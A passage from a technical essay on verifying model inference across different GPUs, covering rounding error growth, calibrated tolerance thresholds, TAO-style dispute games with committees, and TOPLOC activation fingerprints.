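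Karvonen and colleagues left the HuggingFace runs out of their main results for this model and reported them separately. Including them would have widened the honest range so much that computation requiring far fewer resources fell within it. They argue that different software can produce real differences in behaviour, and that users must decide whether to accept them. They state that a deviation comparable to that of an FP8 cache is too large to count as noise.

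The A100 run doesn't fit that criterion well. At 0.61 it is above the FP8 cache's 0.52, and both have an average deviation of 0.02. One token in a thousand deviates by more than 4.02 on the A100, compared with 3.07 for the 4-bit weights. The A100 run still stayed in the honest pool, and there is a good argument for keeping it there, because a provider who runs the agreed software on an ordinary GPU has done nothing a customer would object to. But that argument depends on what the provider did, which the size of the deviation can't establish.

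For practical use, Karvonen and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold from one reference setup, which is much less work than collecting runs from every GPU and software package. The checker degrades this setup on purpose, for example by switching to an FP8 cache, and accepts any deviation up to the size this causes. The threshold also becomes a contract term, "no worse than an FP8 cache". A provider who secretly uses an FP8 cache then passes by design, and the deviations of honest A100 providers serving Qwen3-30B-A3B would be right at the limit.

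Yao and colleagues define honesty by the version of the model that its owner has committed to. They always allow optimisations that only reorder arithmetic, such as fusing kernels or splitting a sum differently. They do not allow approximate versions of mathematical functions, quantization, stopping before the last layer or skipping weights depending on the input, unless the owner declares them in the commitment. Declaring them lets the customer know what it is paying for, but each declared version needs its own calibrated thresholds.

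### New GPUs and new inputs

Yao and colleagues' calibrated thresholds produced no false alarms, but every GPU type they name in their experiments was also among the four used for calibration, so this result doesn't extend to a fifth type. As a rough estimate, if GPU types were random draws from one population, there would be a 2 in 5 chance that the largest difference among five types involved the new one, since 4 of the 10 pairs include it. The data don't show whether that difference would also exceed three times the old maximum.

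Yao and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and call it calibration churn. New devices, kernels or library versions can push honest results past the committed thresholds and trigger disputes between honest parties. They propose an approved list of configurations, each calibrated before use. When honest results on a new configuration drift outside the thresholds, the system would settle the dispute and then update the thresholds. Such disputes would be hard to settle, because a provider with a new GPU and a provider with an undeclared shortcut would both fail the existing thresholds, and both could blame unfamiliar hardware. Whoever settles the dispute could distinguish them only by rerunning the computation on the same new GPU.

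The experiments' software settings further limit what the thresholds cover. The experiments switched off fast approximate arithmetic and turned on the deterministic modes of NVIDIA's libraries, which slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%. The maximum that sets each threshold is taken over device pairs and inputs but not over batch sizes, which changed the results in Thinking Machines' experiments.

Thresholds calibrated on one kind of text may also be wrong for another. The Qwen3-8B experiments used text from C4, a collection of web pages. A prompt full of source code, or in a language that is rare on the web, may produce larger activations, which have larger absolute rounding errors. Relative thresholds adjust for size, but absolute ones don't, and an output must satisfy both. Rounding bounds adapt because the software recomputes them for each input. Calibrating on the kinds of prompts a service receives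 would help, but customers can still send new kinds.

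## How small differences grow across layers and tokens

The thresholds for a single operator assume that the provider and the checker start from the same inputs. When each of them runs the whole model, only the first operator has identical inputs. Every later operator receives inputs that already differ slightly and adds its own rounding differences. A tolerance for the whole run therefore has to allow for how later operators change the differences in their inputs.

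### A bound for the whole network

Suppose layer *m* multiplies the error in its input by at most Λₘ and adds at most Ψₘ of fresh rounding error. If Eₘ is the error after layer *m*, then

Eₘ ≤ Λₘ × Eₘ₋₁ + Ψₘ

Every later layer multiplies that fresh error. In a network of 80 layers that each multiply errors by 1.1, an error in the input is 1.1⁸⁰, or about 2,050, times larger at the output. The table shows how much this growth depends on the factor. Its last column gives the total error at the output if each layer also adds a fresh error of size ψ.

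| Factor per layer | Growth of an error in the input | Total from fresh errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0002 | 10ψ |
| 1.0 | 1 | 80ψ |
| 1.1 | 2,050 | 20,500ψ |
| 1.2 | 2.2 million | 11 million ψ |

This sensitivity makes worst-case bounds useless for a deep network. If each layer passes errors on at a factor of 1 but the best provable bound is 1.1, the 10% overestimate per layer compounds to a 2,050-fold overestimate after 80 layers. Bounds are also rarely within 10%, and for the language models that Yao and colleagues tested, even the bounds on single operators were far looser.

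Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, worked out this recursion for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Each transformer layer has two blocks, one for attention and one that processes each token separately. A block first normalises its input, which means rescaling each token's list of numbers to a standard length. It then computes an update and adds it to the original input. This addition is the residual connection, and the running total that passes from block to block is the residual stream. In simplified form, the factor for block *m* is

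Λₘ = 1 + χ / *m*^υ

The 1 comes from the residual connection, which passes the incoming error on unchanged. The other term is the effect of the block itself. The constant χ increases with the size of the weights, and υ describes how fast the residual stream grows with depth, from 0 (no growth) to 1 (growth in proportion to depth).

With χ = 0.1 and 80 blocks, an error in the input grows about 2,050 times if υ is 0, about 5 times if υ is 0.5 and about 1.6 times if υ is 1. In general, the bound grows exponentially with depth when υ is 0 but only polynomially when υ is 1. A growing stream slows the growth of errors because of the normalisation. If the norm of a token's vector grows tenfold, rescaling the vector to the standard length divides any error in it by ten times as much.

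A χ of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the real constants are much less favourable. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers. If they are typically around 1 in size, the bound allows normalisation alone to magnify the largest error 32.5 times. In practice, normalising such a list barely changes it, and an error spread at random over its entries stays about the same size. Reaching 32.5 would require one entry to hold about half the list's squared length, and the errors in the other 4,095 to all push the result the same way. Even a factor of 2 per block would turn a single FP32 rounding error into a bound of about 7 × 10¹⁶ after 80 blocks, so any answer would pass.

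### Residual connections and normalisation

The residual connection makes error growth harder to limit because it keeps the factor in the bound from falling below 1. Without it, rounding errors would fade, but so would the differences between prompts. Budzinskiy and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a transformer without residual connections quickly loses sensitivity to its input as depth increases.

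Normalisation shrinks existing errors when the residual stream is large and magnifies them when it is small. It also adds its own rounding error. RMSNorm, the version in most recent models, adds only a small relative error whatever the input. The older LayerNorm subtracts the average first, and when one entry is far larger than the rest, as often happens in large language models, its accuracy depends on the other entries.

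Designers of deep models commonly start training with smaller weights in the last step of each block, but this may not slow the growth of relative error. If smaller weights shrink the residual stream in the same proportion as the error, the relative error stays the same. Experiments with GPT-2, a 2019 model, supported this prediction, but there is little other evidence. The analysis covers worst cases and leaves out mixture-of-experts models and the KV cache, both of which matter to commercial providers.

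### Measured growth with depth

Yao and colleagues measured the average difference between GPUs at every operator in BERT-large, Qwen3-8B and ResNet-152, running in FP32. Typical differences were between 0.000001 and 0.00001 and stayed level from the first operators to the last, apart from spikes at particular places.

These differences include everything inherited from earlier operators. Growth of 10% per layer over 80 layers would have made the last differences thousands of times larger than the first. A tenfold rise would need average growth of only 2.9% per layer. For these models and GPUs, the errors were much closer to the 1.0 row of the table, or a row slightly below it, than to the 1.1 row.

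It is less clear why the differences stay level. Normalisation is an obvious candidate, but the differences also stayed level in ResNet-152, whose normalisation layers use constants fixed during training and so don't adapt to the size of the activations at inference. Rounding errors of opposite sign may also cancel. Yao and colleagues don't separate these causes, so it is hard to predict whether a new architecture would show the same pattern. They also plotted averages, which can stay level while a few elements drift a long way.

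Subtraction can suddenly make a small relative error large. Suppose one GPU rounds an intermediate total to 256 and another rounds it to 258, the next value BF16 can represent. If the next step subtracts 256, the results are 0 and 2. The absolute difference is still 2, but the relative difference has grown from under 1% to 100%. Ong and colleagues trace most BF16 errors in transformers to cancellations like this in the residual stream, which leave an exact zero in one run and not in the other.

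### Measured growth with token position

During text generation, rounding errors also carry over from earlier tokens to later ones, because the model computes each new token partly from the KV cache.

Ong and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 2,000 queries in BF16, one token at a time, then recomputed the activations for each whole text in a single pass. They compared the 128 largest activations in the last layer between the two runs. Where the exponents matched, the gap between the mantissas rose with token position. They describe this rise as moderate and attribute it to compounding errors in the cache. At the 2,048th token, the exponents still matched for 99.5% of these activations.

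The structure of a transformer gives a reason to expect this. A cached value used in layer 20 depends only on the layers below it, whichever token it belongs to. If the text is fixed, an error can pass through each layer at most once on its way to an output, however many tokens the text has. A longer text adds more sources of error but doesn't increase the number of times each one can be magnified. Budzinskiy and colleagues' bound on how much attention magnifies errors doesn't depend on the number of tokens either.

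Attention over a long text involves longer sums, which add more new rounding error. The worst case is misleading here too, because a trained model usually gives almost all the weight to a few tokens, and the remaining terms are too small to affect the total. In an example from Budzinskiy and colleagues with a million tokens, of which only 100 matter, their bound on the relative error of the softmax is about 140 times the unit roundoff, instead of about a million times.

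These results are for ordinary text. Ong and colleagues warn that somebody might search for prompts that cause many cancellations early on, with effects that cascade through a long answer. A customer could use such a prompt to make an honest provider fail the check.

### When a near tie changes the text

So far the text has been fixed. When each party generates its own text, one changed token can change everything after it, as happened with the Feynman prompt.

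Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, A and B, by greedy decoding. On the provider's GPU their logits are 12.4003 and 12.3998, so it picks A. On the checker's GPU, rounding lowers A's logit by 0.0004 and raises B's by 0.0003. The logits are now 12.3999 and 12.4001, so the checker gets B. If these are the only candidates, the probability of A has fallen by less than 0.02 percentage points, from just above 50% to just below. But greedy decoding must pick one token or the other, so this small change is enough to switch the output from A to B.

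If rounding moves each logit by at most ε, it can't change which token ranks first when the top logit leads by more than 2ε. At the upper end of the typical FP32 differences in TAO, ε is 0.00001, so only leads below 0.00002 are at risk. BF16 values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding a logit of about 12 to BF16 can move it by 0.03. This puts leads of up to about 0.06 at risk, which corresponds to probabilities of 51.5% and 48.5% for two tokens. That range is about 3,000 times wider, which fits with Yuan and colleagues' finding that answers diverged far more often in BF16 than in FP32.

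Rare flips add up over a long answer. If each token has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, 63% of answers will diverge within 1,000 tokens.

Random sampling has the same problem even when both parties use the same random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues study a common method, the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose tokens A and B have logits of 12.4000 and 11.9000, which aren't close. If their random numbers are 0.3000 and 0.7998, the totals are 12.7000 and 12.6998, and a small rounding difference can change which token is picked. When Karvonen and colleagues gave both sides the same seed and made the checker follow the provider's text, over 98% of the tokens matched. Even at a 98% match rate, two independently generated answers would have only a 13% chance of agreeing for 100 tokens.

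After a token flips, the two runs are processing different texts, and their activations can differ as much as those of two unrelated sentences. A threshold loose enough to allow for that would also accept activations from the wrong model.

Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing on a tie-break rule in advance. If several candidates are within a set margin of each other, the provider must pick, for example, the one that comes first alphabetically. This settles exact ties, but it moves the point where honest parties can disagree from a lead of zero to a lead equal to the margin. Suppose the margin is 0.01, B comes first alphabetically and A has the higher logit. If A leads by 0.0099 on one GPU and by 0.0101 on another, the rule picks B on the first and A on the second. A checker therefore has to accept either token when the lead is close to the margin, whatever margin is chosen.

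### Replaying the provider's tokens

Feeding the provider's own tokens through the model, instead of generating new ones, keeps a flip at one token from affecting later tokens. The provider's activations still contain rounding errors from its cache, and Ong and colleagues found that these errors rise moderately.

Replay takes the provider's earlier tokens as given, so the checker still has to test whether each was a reasonable choice. In the two-logit example, the logit of the provider's token is 0.0002 below that of the checker's token, a gap that rounding could easily explain. Rounding would be a very poor explanation for a gap of 5.

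A match between activations shows that they belong to the text, but not that the model chose the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, run the correct model over it once, and submit activations that match perfectly. Ong and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own scheme, since a provider could write the answer with a small model and run the large one only once, at the end.

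### Restarting from committed values

Replaying tokens stops the text from diverging, but differences still grow across layers. A checker can avoid inheriting error from earlier layers by starting partway through the network. The provider commits to its activations at certain points, and the checker takes the values at one point as input, runs the layers up to the next point and compares the results there. No error is inherited because both parties start from identical numbers.

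If each of 80 layers multiplied errors by 1.1 and added ψ, the error bound would be 20,500ψ for the whole network, 16ψ for ten layers, and ψ for a single layer. Yao and colleagues can use rounding bounds only because they apply them after the dispute has narrowed to one operator whose inputs both parties accept.

Restarting also works across time. Yao and colleagues propose committing to the state after each generated token, including its logits and any choice of sub-networks. The early part of an answer could then become final while a later part was still in dispute. The same applies to training, where each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

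A check that restarts from the provider's committed values is valid only if those values are correct. If the provider cheated in layer 5, a check of layers 11 to 20 that starts from the committed values after layer 10 will pass, because those layers were computed correctly from the wrong input. Someone also has to check the earlier slice and confirm that the hash of its outputs matches the hash of the next slice's inputs.

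The provider must also be able to produce the exact numbers it committed to. Recomputing them later may not work, because a different batch can change the bits and therefore the hash. The provider can save them instead, but the activations of one layer of Llama 3.1 8B in BF16 take up 8,192 bytes per token, so saving all 32 layers for a 2,000-token answer takes about 520 megabytes.

Finally, restarting removes earlier differences from the comparison but not from the provider's answer. Suppose every slice of a network deviates by just under its threshold τ. Every slice passes, but the deviations still combine in the provider's run according to the same recursion as before. With 80 slices, the total could reach 80τ if errors pass through unchanged, or 20,500τ if each slice multiplies them by 1.1. Honest rounding errors don't seem to build up like this, given the flat error profiles in TAO, but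 a dishonest provider may choose deviations that don't cancel.

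## Locating the disputed operator when no two runs match

A dispute game that compares hashes stops at the first rounding difference, which is usually harmless. Stopping at the first large difference instead isn't a reliable fix, because the search depends on a property of exact equality that closeness doesn't have.

### Why closeness breaks the search

Unlike equality, closeness within a threshold is not transitive. With a threshold of 1, the values 0 and 0.8 agree, and so do 0.8 and 1.6, but 0 and 1.6 do not. A checker's result can therefore be close to both the provider's result and another honest checker's result, even when those two are too far apart to agree.

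In the exact-match game, all honest reruns produce the same bits, so every honest checker finds the same first step where the results differ. Everything before that step matched, so the parties have identical inputs to it, and only one output is correct. With a tolerance, the parties' inputs to the first step where results differ by more than the tolerance are close but not identical, several outputs are acceptable, and another checker may find a different first step.

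In this example, a network has eight operators, each of which passes on the error in its input unchanged and adds some of its own. The table shows how far each party's result is from the exact answer, in millionths. The provider cheats at operator 5, where it adds an error of 1.5. All other errors are honest rounding, and the threshold is 1 at every operator.

| Operator | Provider | Checker A | Checker B | Provider minus A | Provider minus B |
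|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The two checkers never differ from each other by more than 0.8. Suppose each of them searches by halving.

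- Checker A finds a gap of 0.4 after operator 4, which is acceptable, so it moves to the second half. The gap after operator 6 is 2.0 and the gap after operator 5 is 1.8. It accuses operator 5.
- Checker B finds a gap of 1.2 after operator 4, so it stays in the first half. The gap after operator 2 is 0.8, which passes, and the gap after operator 3 is 1.1. It accuses operator 3.

Both checkers are right that the final result is wrong, but B has accused an operator that the provider ran honestly. If a referee reruns operator 3 on the provider's input, 0.4, and rounds as B does, it gets 0.3. The provider's 0.6 differs from this by well under the threshold, so B loses the dispute and the fraud at operator 5 goes unpunished.

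A threshold of 1 is slightly too tight for this pair of machines, because rounding alone puts their results 1.2 apart after operator 4. Raising it to 1.3 would lead both checkers to operator 5, but it would also let through more small frauds, and some other machine might still exceed it.

The operator that a search identifies also depends on which outputs it compares, because a deviation can shrink from one operator to the next. Suppose the gap is 1.5 after operator 3, which exceeds the tolerance, but operator 4 reduces it to 0.6, which is within the tolerance. A search that starts by comparing the results after operator 4 will miss operator 3, whereas a search that compares all eight outputs at once will identify it.

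Yao and colleagues explain that TAO has a fixed selection rule because two honest parties may otherwise disagree about which part of the network is at fault. TAO fixes how the network is divided, the thresholds and the order of inspection, so the choice is mechanical once a checker has its numbers. But each checker computes those numbers on its own GPU, so two checkers can apply the same rule and accuse different operators.

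### How TAO runs a dispute

Before any job starts, the model's owner hashes each block of weights together with its number format and shape, and builds a Merkle tree over the hashes. A second tree covers the graph, with one leaf per operator recording its type, its settings and the operators that feed it. The owner then publishes both roots and the calibrated thresholds as a commitment. A provider who swaps in smaller weights or drops a layer cannot produce valid proofs during a dispute.

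The provider runs the job on a GPU of its choice and posts a single hash of the two roots, the input, the output and metadata, including the GPU type, the kernel versions and the length of the challenge window. A smart contract keeps the record and holds the deposits. If nobody objects before the window closes, the contract pays the provider.

A checker who reruns the job and gets an output outside the thresholds can object. The contract then freezes the provider's deposit, and the search for the disputed operator begins.

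1. The provider cuts the disputed part of the network into N slices of consecutive operators. For each slice it posts the positions of the first and last operators, a hash of the numbers going in, a hash of the numbers coming out, and Merkle proofs that the weights and operators belong to the committed model.
2. The checker verifies the proofs, reruns slices and compares the numbers coming out of them with the provider's.
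3. The checker names the first slice whose outputs exceed the thresholds. In doing so it accepts all the earlier slices.
4. The provider cuts the named slice into N smaller ones, and the parties repeat the process until one operator is left. A party that misses a deadline loses the round.

A slice can output more than one array. If a cut falls in the middle of a transformer block, for example, later operators need both the partly finished update and the residual stream that bypasses it, so the checker has to compare both.

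For each array, the checker computes the absolute and relative difference of every element, takes 22 percentiles of each, and divides each percentile by its threshold from calibration. The slice fails if any of the 44 ratios exceeds 1. Suppose, as before, that the absolute thresholds at the 50th, 99th and 100th percentiles are 3, 15 and 60 millionths, and the observed differences are 2, 18 and 40 millionths. The ratios are 0.67, 1.2 and 0.67, so the slice fails at the 99th percentile even though its median and largest differences are within their thresholds.

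The checker can't tell from hashes alone whether two runs agree within tolerance, so the provider has to send the activations themselves. If the model has 4,096 numbers per token at a cut, sending them in FP32 takes about 16 megabytes per 1,000 tokens.

The provider's initial hash covers none of these activations. The provider commits to them only after somebody objects, as it cuts the slices. An honest provider must therefore have saved them or be able to reproduce them exactly, which is probably why TAO turns on the deterministic modes of NVIDIA's libraries during ordinary runs too. The delay gives a dishonest provider some freedom. It can't change its false output, but after the objection it can run the correct model and then choose the operators in which to hide the difference between the false output and the correct one.

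### Which inputs the checker starts from

To rerun a slice from the middle of the network, the checker needs input activations. It could compute them itself by running the model from the prompt, or use the ones the provider committed to. This choice determines who gets the blame for an error introduced earlier in the network.

Yao and colleagues don't say outright whether the checker runs a slice from the provider's activations or from its own. Several details suggest the provider's. A checker who names a slice is "implicitly agreeing" on its inputs, the inputs of the last operator are "already committed", and the published input hash of a slice matches only the provider's exact numbers. But Yao and colleagues also write that when a slice exceeds its thresholds, the discrepancy lies "within or upstream of" it. If both parties started the slice from the same numbers, an upstream error couldn't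 cause a difference between their outputs. The calibrated thresholds also fit better with the checker using its own activations, because they come from comparing complete runs and so include drift from earlier operators.

If the checker uses its own activations, the search runs as in the table and finds the operator where the accumulated gap crosses the threshold. That operator may have added very little to the gap.

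If the checker starts each slice from the provider's activations, the gap it finds reflects only differences that arose inside that slice. Suppose the example network is cut into eight slices of one operator each, and the checkers' rounding errors stay the same when they restart from slightly different inputs. For operators 1 to 5, checker A now finds gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 1.4, and checker B finds 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 1.4. Both correctly flag operator 5.

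Even with restarting, B can get stuck if the provider cuts the network in two. The slice containing operators 1 to 4 starts from the prompt, so B still finds a gap of 1.2 at its end and names it. The provider then cuts that slice in two. Operators 1 and 2 produce a gap of 0.8, and operators 3 and 4, restarted from the provider's numbers, produce 0.4. Neither gap exceeds the threshold, so B has no slice left to name. This can't happen in the exact-match game, because if a slice has matching inputs and different outputs, at least one of its halves must also give a different output when restarted from matching inputs. With a tolerance, a slice's gap can exceed the threshold even when neither half's gap does.

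Starting from the provider's activations is also fairer to an honest provider, because errors in an operator's inputs don't count against that operator. However, once a slice passes, any deviation in it becomes part of the agreed inputs, and the checker can't dispute it later.

### Deciding the last operator

Once the dispute has narrowed to one operator, its type and inputs are settled, and only the provider's output is in question. The checker reruns the operator and tests whether each element of that output is within its worst-case rounding bound. If any element is outside its bound, the checker asks for a proof. Otherwise, it asks a committee to vote on the output using the much tighter calibrated thresholds.

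In the bound check, the provider must prove cryptographically that a reference FP32 execution of that operator on the committed inputs gives a certain result, that the bound formula gives certain limits, and that every element of the provider's output lies within those limits. The contract verifies the proof, and the provider loses the dispute if it can't supply a valid one. Only one operator out of thousands needs this slow proving. Nobody has to trust a committee or anyone's measurements, but they do have to trust the proof system, the contract and the bound formulas, which assume that the GPU rounds as the IEEE standard requires.

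In the committee vote, several members rerun the operator from the committed inputs. Each member computes the error percentiles between the provider's output and its own, then votes on whether they are within the thresholds. The majority decides. Members need far less computing power than the provider because they run only one operator. The verdict is sound only if most members are honest and the calibrated thresholds suit the provider's hardware.

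Yao and colleagues assume an honest majority whenever the committee meets. This assumption is safer when the committee is larger and the pool it is drawn from is more honest. If 20% of the pool is dishonest, a random committee of five has a dishonest majority about 6% of the time, and a committee of fifteen about 0.4% of the time.

The payments may also affect the votes. Yao and colleagues say that committee members receive the same fee for settling a dispute whatever the outcome. TAO can also send unchallenged jobs to a committee at random. In those cases, members get a fee paid by users if they clear the provider and a share of its forfeited deposit if they convict. If that share is larger than the fee, a member who cares only about money prefers to convict.

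Even honest members can disagree, because they too run the operator on different GPUs. Suppose the threshold is 1, the provider's result is 1.2, and three members get 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The gaps are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, so the provider wins by two votes to one. If the members had got 0, 0.1 and 0.6, the provider would have lost two to one. In close cases, the decision therefore depends on which GPUs the members own.

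### What a dispute costs

Yao and colleagues built TAO on PyTorch and ran the contracts on Holesky, an Ethereum test network. They measured disputes on BERT-large, Qwen3-8B, ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5, with thresholds calibrated on the same four GPU types as before. The table shows the results when the provider splits the disputed part in two each round. A forward pass is one run through the whole network, and gas is the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation and storage.

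| Model | Rounds | Checker's compute, in forward passes | Gas for the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 11 | 0.50–1.06 | 1.98 million |
| ResNet-152 | 11 | 0.51–1.05 | 1.98 million |
| Stable Diffusion v1-5 | 12 | 0.39–1.24 | 2.07 million |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 0.46–1.00 | 2.16 million |

Eleven halvings are enough to search 2,048 operators, which fits the size of these graphs. Cutting into more slices per round (a larger N) shortens the search. On BERT-large, the average fell from about 11 rounds at N = 2 to about 3 when N was 12 or more. The time per dispute fell sharply up to about N = 6 and then levelled off, because the first round covers the most operators and takes the longest. Yao and colleagues recommend N between 8 and 12, since larger values make the proofs in each round bigger.

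The compute figures cover only the dispute and exclude the full rerun that led the checker to object. They vary within each model because the arithmetic is spread unevenly across the graph, so a path through the heavy matrix multiplications takes more compute than one that avoids them.

At the low end of these ranges, some disputes take less than half the computation of a full forward pass. Rerunning both halves in the opening round would already take one full pass, so the checker must be rerunning only one half, probably the earlier one, and moving on to the other if the first passes. This shortcut is safe with hashes, because a mismatch that isn't in one half has to be in the other, but with a tolerance it can lead the checker by elimination to a half that would also have passed.

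The gas used in a dispute depends on the number of rounds and hardly at all on the size of the model, since doubling the number of operators adds only one round. In the table, each extra round adds about 89,000 gas to a fixed cost of about a million. The initial commitments may cost more overall, because every job requires one, at about 226,000 gas, whether or not anyone objects. At these prices, commitments cost more in total than disputes unless more than about one job in nine is disputed.

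The 0.3% slowdown comes from timing Qwen3-8B on 100 text samples with the deterministic settings on and off. It doesn't include the overhead of FP32, which TAO uses throughout. A provider that normally serves in BF16 would incur that overhead too. The timings leave out network delays, which could matter when the provider has to send activations in every round.

The tests also used a favourable kind of fault, since the search works best on a large error in a single place. Yao and colleagues disturbed operators separately, and their per-round timings come from eight disputes, each over a different operator.

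### Errors spread over many operators

Suppose instead that the provider in the eight-operator example adds an error of 0.9 at every operator, just under the threshold of 1. The final output is off by 7.2. A checker who reruns the model from the prompt sees a gap about seven times the threshold and objects.

The search can't lead to a ruling against the provider here. If the checker compares complete runs, the gap first exceeds the threshold of 1 at operator 2, where it is about 1.8. The referee reruns operator 2 from the provider's committed input, finds a gap of about 0.9 and clears the provider. If the checker restarts from the provider's activations at every operator, it finds eight gaps of about 0.9 and has no operator to accuse. Either way, the checker loses the dispute and the deposit that TAO requires from anyone who objects.

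TAO in effect defines a result as correct if every operator's output is close to what its inputs should produce. By that definition the provider did nothing wrong. A customer who cares about the final output will find this unsatisfying, especially in a real network, which has thousands of operators instead of eight. The definition also makes checking harder, because the initial commitment contains no activations. Unless the provider publishes them separately, a checker has to risk its deposit before it can find out whether any operator is out of bounds.

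How much a provider can gain in this way depends on the size of the thresholds and on how far the small deviations add up. If 5,000 operators each added 0.00003 and every deviation reached the output unchanged and in the same direction, the total would be 0.15, enough to reverse a near tie between two tokens but not a clear preference. Yao and colleagues tested simulated attackers that could spread their deviations over the whole network, and none changed the next token within the calibrated thresholds.

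A stricter system could also set a limit for the output of a whole slice, based on how much honest runs of that slice differ. Rounding errors in honest runs partly cancel, so this limit could be much lower than the sum of the operators' limits. But a slice could then fail even though each of its operators passed, and the referee would have to rerun the whole slice.

Another approach is to combine the results of many searches. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) does this for a simpler claim, the average of a model's scores over a sample of inputs. The provider breaks the claimed total into partial sums, and the checker follows them down to a single input. Honest evaluators sometimes disagree about an input, so one mismatch proves little. The checker therefore repeats the descent many times and counts the mismatches.

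Honest evaluators disagree at some rate κ, and the tolerance gap *g* is the distance between claims the check should accept and claims it should reject. An honest claim leads to mismatches at a rate of at most about κ, and a false one at a rate of at least about *g* − κ, so the checker can tell them apart only if κ is less than half of *g*. If *g* is 10% and κ is 2%, the rates are 2% and 8%, and enough repetitions will separate them. If κ is 5%, both rates are 5% and repetition doesn't help. The number of evaluations grows as 1/*g* for the checker and 1/*g*² for the provider, so halving the gap doubles the checker's work and quadruples the provider's.

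This method suits a total made up of separate evaluations. The operators of a network form a chain, each working on the output of the last, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to TAO's search. Both methods require honest disagreement to stay well below the fraud one wants to catch.

### Blame for an inherited deviation

Misattribution means blaming a deviation on an operator or party that didn't cause it. In TAO, one provider runs the whole job, and when the dispute reaches its last operator, the committee uses that provider's committed inputs. Accusing the wrong operator therefore doesn't convict an honest provider at that step, but it can make an honest checker lose its deposit. If the committee instead used activations from its own run of the model, an honest provider could lose the dispute because of drift from earlier operators.

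The danger is greater when several providers share a model. Suppose one provider runs layers 1 to 40 and sends its activations to a second, which runs layers 41 to 80. The first adds a deviation of 0.9, just within a threshold of 1, and the second adds 0.2 of honest rounding error. A checker then runs the whole model from the prompt. If its own rounding error after layer 40 is 0.5 in the same direction, it finds a gap of 0.4 there. If that error returns to zero by the last layer, it finds a gap of 1.1 at the end. It would then blame the second provider, which contributed only 0.2.

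The gap can also grow without anyone adding to it. If a later layer multiplies errors by 10, a harmless difference of 0.3 in its input becomes 3 in its output. Rerunning each provider's part from the activations it actually received solves both problems. This requires both providers to commit to the same hash of the activations passed between them. Otherwise, each could claim that the other had sent or received different numbers.

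Steps that choose between candidates cause a harder problem. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) studies computers that each merge the same candidate vectors by scoring them and averaging the best *m*. If two candidates have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one a computer keeps. When the two candidates differ by Δ, the averages differ by Δ/*m*, however small the difference in scores. With *m* = 4 and two candidates that differ by 2 in some entry, a rounding difference of a millionth in a score can move that entry of the average by 0.5. In a test of this kind of merge, changing only the order of addition made the computers' records diverge.

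When a step selects options by comparing scores, no tolerance on its inputs guarantees a tolerance on its output, because a tiny difference can change the selection if two scores are nearly tied. Routing in a mixture-of-experts model is such a step. Rerunning the whole step from the provider's committed activations doesn't protect an honest provider, because the referee recomputes the scores and may round them differently, which can lead it to select different experts.

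Splitting the step into scoring and selection protects it. If the provider commits to the scores, a referee can check them with a tolerance and then check the selection exactly, because comparing the committed scores involves no rounding. A search that narrows a dispute to single operators makes this split whenever scoring and selection are separate operators. But a slice that contains both can still fail in an honest run. The search would then continue inside that slice, find the scores within tolerance and the selection correct, and end without finding a faulty operator.

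## Compact fingerprints of activations

In a TAO dispute, the provider sends the activations themselves, about 16 megabytes per 1,000 tokens for each cut through the network. That is manageable in a rare dispute but too much to send with every answer. A fingerprint is a much smaller summary, typically a few bytes per token, that stays similar when the activations are similar. The provider can attach fingerprints to every answer, and a checker can spot-check an answer by rerunning it and comparing the fingerprints.

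### Why rounding before hashing fails

The simplest approach is to round the activations coarsely before hashing them, so that small differences disappear. At one decimal place, 0.312 and 0.314 both round to 0.3. But 0.349 and 0.351 round to 0.3 and 0.4, and some numbers will lie near a boundary however wide the rounding steps are. If even one number rounds differently, the result is a completely different hash. If activations in two honest runs differ by 1% of the width of a step, each has about a 1% chance of rounding differently. The chance that all 4,096 activations of a single token round to the same values in both runs is then 0.99⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about one in a billion billion.

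A family of functions is locality-sensitive if nearby inputs are likely to give the same output and distant inputs are unlikely to. More precisely, two inputs within a distance *r* give the same output with probability at least *p*₁, and two inputs further apart than some larger distance do so with probability at most *p*₂, where *p*₁ > *p*₂. Fingerprints of activations follow this idea loosely. They preserve a few numbers, which the checker uses to compute how far apart two runs are. It then compares the result with a threshold, so two honest runs don't need identical fingerprints.

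A cryptographic hash commits the provider to every bit of the activations, but many different sets of activations share the same fingerprint. The fingerprint therefore has to contain numbers that stay nearly the same across honest runs but change when the provider runs a different computation.

### The largest activations

Ong and colleagues presented TOPLOC at ICML in 2025. It comes from Prime Intellect, which trains open models on GPUs contributed by outsiders. TOPLOC fingerprints the activations of the last layer, because a different prompt or different weights anywhere earlier in the network will normally change them. For each group of 32 tokens in the answer, it keeps the 128 activations that are largest in absolute value. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 last-layer activations per token, so TOPLOC keeps 128 of the 131,072 in each group.

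Large activations are the most stable because rounding error depends on the size of the terms in a sum, not the size of the result. If rounding can shift any activation by 0.03, an activation of 12 might become 12.03, a change of 0.25%, while one of 0.02 might become 0.05 or −0.01. Small values often result from large terms cancelling, and Ong and colleagues found that most of the BF16 errors in transformers came from such cancellation. When they compared exponents for different numbers of retained values, mismatches were rarest among the largest activations.

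Choosing the largest values also keeps the selection fairly stable, because rounding can only swap values close to the cut-off. It can't move an activation of 0.02 into the top 128.

### Packing the values into a polynomial

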